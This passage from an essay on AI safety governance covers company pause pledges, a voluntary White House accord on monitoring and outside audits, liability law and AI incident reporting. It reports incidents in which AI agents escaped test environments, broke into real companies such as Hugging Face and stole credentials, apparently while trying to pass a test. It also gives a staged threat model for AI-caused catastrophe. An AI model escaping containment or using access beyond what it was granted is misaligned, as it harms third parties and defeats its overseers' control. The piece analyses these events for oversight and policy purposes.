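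They acknowledge other weaknesses. AI developers talk about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing talked about theirs. Engineers can measure a scorched seal, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning. The evidence cited, such as the resignations of safety researchers and repeated changes to company policies, also fits organisations that are learning under difficult conditions.

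They propose a way to tell learning from drift. A company that is learning would change its safety rules when it gets new information about safety, while one that is drifting would loosen them after its competitors make a move. OpenAI's rule about severe alerts looks like learning, because it followed a failure and made stopping easier.

In February 2026, by contrast, Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It would no longer commit to pausing unless it had a significant lead over its rivals. This change counts as drift under the test that Barkett and colleagues propose.

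The argument for the change has some merit, however. A pause by one company may achieve little if its customers and staff move to a less cautious one. Anthropic also made the change openly, whereas the people involved in the deviance Vaughan described hardly noticed it. But at most one company can be well ahead of all the others, so if each promises to pause only when it has such a lead, the rest will keep going. The companies have bad incentives even if everyone involved sincerely wants to be safe. The test therefore also needs to cover whether a change forced by competition was a mistake.

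### Promises to the White House

Governments can change those incentives by binding every company at once. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord instead. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* describes its four layers. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors ensure that problems get fixed.

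The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency, and it does not say who the auditors will be or what they must test. Much of what it asks for already existed at OpenAI in July. The company had monitoring software and security responders, and OpenAI (2026) announced at the time that its Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review of the incident. But the monitoring did not cover the tests that went wrong, and the responders' knowledge did not reach the right people. The accord's main addition would be a regular outside audit, which might catch a gap in monitoring.

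On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), so the auditors would start before the companies had finished the standards. The companies would also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January. These deadlines make the companies' promises easier to check, but the only penalty for missing one is embarrassment.

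People who regard this as a failure of governance can point to the 737 MAX, where the manufacturer's own employees did much of the checking. The FAA at least had the power to ground the aircraft. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) had already argued that outsiders could not verify AI companies' claims about safety because so much of the work was secret. It proposed that companies document their tests and decisions so that others can check them. The timing also supports the critics, since the accord came two months after agents had broken into real companies, when a government might have been expected to demand more.

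The administration's case rests on the benefits of AI and on competition with other countries. Vice President JD Vance prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, warns that large companies could use safety rules as a "moat" against smaller rivals. Supporters can add that officials know less about the technology than developers do, and that detailed rules could soon be out of date.

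These are good arguments against some regulations, such as a law prescribing a particular kind of test environment, which might well be obsolete within a year. They are much weaker against a duty to report break-ins or to admit an investigator, since neither depends on the details of the technology. A duty that applied only to the few companies with the most powerful models would also hardly keep small firms out.

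The administration is also less passive than the accord alone suggests. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Ferguson has opened an investigation into several AI companies and that he and Trump promise to enforce existing laws strictly. Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) describes a new group of senior officials under the director of national intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the group was created on 4 October and is to report within 120 days, which would be about the start of February 2027. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

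Even a voluntary promise can matter in court. Kierans and colleagues explain that American judges decide negligence by asking what precautions were reasonable, and that following common practice is not always a defence. In 1932 a court found a tugboat at fault for having no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost so little compared with the cargo. If six leading companies publicly agree that outside audits are necessary, a company that skips them will find it harder to argue that it acted reasonably. But liability makes companies pay after harm occurs, so although it could deter another break-in, no court could award damages after human extinction.

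Binding rules have come more slowly. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that could pose risks across society, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is in this group. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties only in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face incident. Audits in Illinois are not due until 2028, by which time the companies will probably have replaced their present models several times.

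In September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel could prevent a government from mistaking a runaway test for a deliberate attack. But a government can send a warning only after somebody understands what is happening, and OpenAI took a week after the break-in to learn that its own agents were responsible. The warning must also reach the people monitoring for attacks. In 1995, Norway sent a letter notifying Russia of a research rocket launch, but the notice did not reach Russian radar operators.

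### From a break-in to a catastrophe

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concludes that AI companies can "no longer guarantee" that agents will stay inside their test environments. Strictly speaking, the companies never had such a guarantee, because earlier agents were just worse at getting out, and people mistook this for good containment. The shortage of incidents before 2026 may therefore reflect the older models' limited abilities more than the quality of human supervision. For the same reason, a few months of incidents are a weak basis for predicting how often stronger models will escape.

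The published record is also selective. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote most of it about themselves, and companies that looked less carefully would have had less to disclose. Anthropic deserves credit for finding incidents that its victims had missed. OpenAI disclosed promptly once it knew the cause, but Hugging Face had already made the break-in public and, as The Decoder reports, contacted the FBI. Neither case shows what a company would do about an incident that nobody else could discover.

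None of these incidents came close to ending civilisation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that for that to happen, the harm would also have to spread widely, attempts to stop it would have to fail, and people would have to be unable to recover. The paper insists that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole sequence. In July 2026 the agents stole credentials and some private data. Most were trying to pass a test, and some refused to join the attack. Hugging Face defended itself, and OpenAI's engineers could still switch the model off.

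By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with that family of models. They later found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.
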